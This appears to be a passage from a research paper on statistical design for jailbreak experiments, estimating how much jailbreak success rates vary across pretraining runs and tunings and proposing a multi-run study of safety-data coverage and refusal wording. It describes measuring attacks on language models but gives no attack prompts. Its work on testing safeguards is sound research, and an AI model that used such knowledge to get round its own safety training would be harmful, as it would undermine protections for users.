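Most experiments on jailbreaks train one model per condition, which is risky because results vary between pretraining runs. Chang and colleagues picked one model for each of two pretraining datasets, compared how often jailbreaks worked on them, and checked whether the order matched the averages over all six models from each dataset. The order was wrong in 23.4% of comparisons. It was wrong 45% of the time when the averages were less than a point apart, but only 0.6% of the time when they were at least 8 points apart.

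The size of the error follows from how much models vary. The standard deviation between runs on one dataset, $\sigma_B$, was 2.7 percentage points, and the standard deviation between tunings of one run, $\sigma_P$, was 2.1 points. With $n_B$ pretraining runs and $n_P$ tunings of each, the standard error of a dataset's average is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n_B}+\frac{\sigma_P^2}{n_B\,n_P}}.$$

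| Design for one dataset | Models | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| One run, tuned once | 1 | 3.4 points |
| One run, tuned four times | 4 | 2.9 points |
| Two runs, each tuned once | 2 | 2.4 points |
| Three runs, each tuned once | 3 | 2.0 points |
| Twelve runs, each tuned once | 12 | 1.0 point |

Tuning the same base model repeatedly doesn't help much, because it doesn't average out the error from the training run that produced that model. Three separate training runs are a reasonable minimum. Comparing two datasets multiplies the error by $\sqrt{2}$, so the standard error of the difference is about 4.9 points with one model per dataset and still 2.8 with three.

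A study of safety data can make a more precise comparison by tuning the same base models under every condition. If a run raises the success rate by the same amount whichever safety data it gets, its effect cancels out of the difference between conditions. With one base model and one tuning per condition, the standard error would then fall from 4.9 points to about 3. But the exchange of safety data suggests that runs don't respond to a change in exactly the same way, so a study still needs several runs. It also shouldn't judge a change by the template that works best on one run, since a different template would probably work best on another.

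By this standard, the smaller differences in experiments on coverage and refusal wording are weak evidence. Wu and colleagues found a two-point gap between datasets on StrongREJECT with Llama 3.1 8B, which could easily come from the order of the training examples if larger models vary as much as these small ones. Kumar and colleagues found a fall from 60.0% to 23.5% with supplied openings, which is much too large to come from example order, although they tested only one base model.

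Researchers could also repeat the exchange of safety data in a way that separates the effect of coverage from the effect of how refusals are written. They could take three pretraining runs and tune each one three ways: on the original safety data, on that data with more kinds of prompt added, and on the original prompts with differently written refusals. Adding a helpful-only version of each run would make twelve models. The base models that Chang and colleagues used are already public, and tuning and testing twelve models for the exchange took about 380 GPU-hours, roughly half of what pretraining one took.
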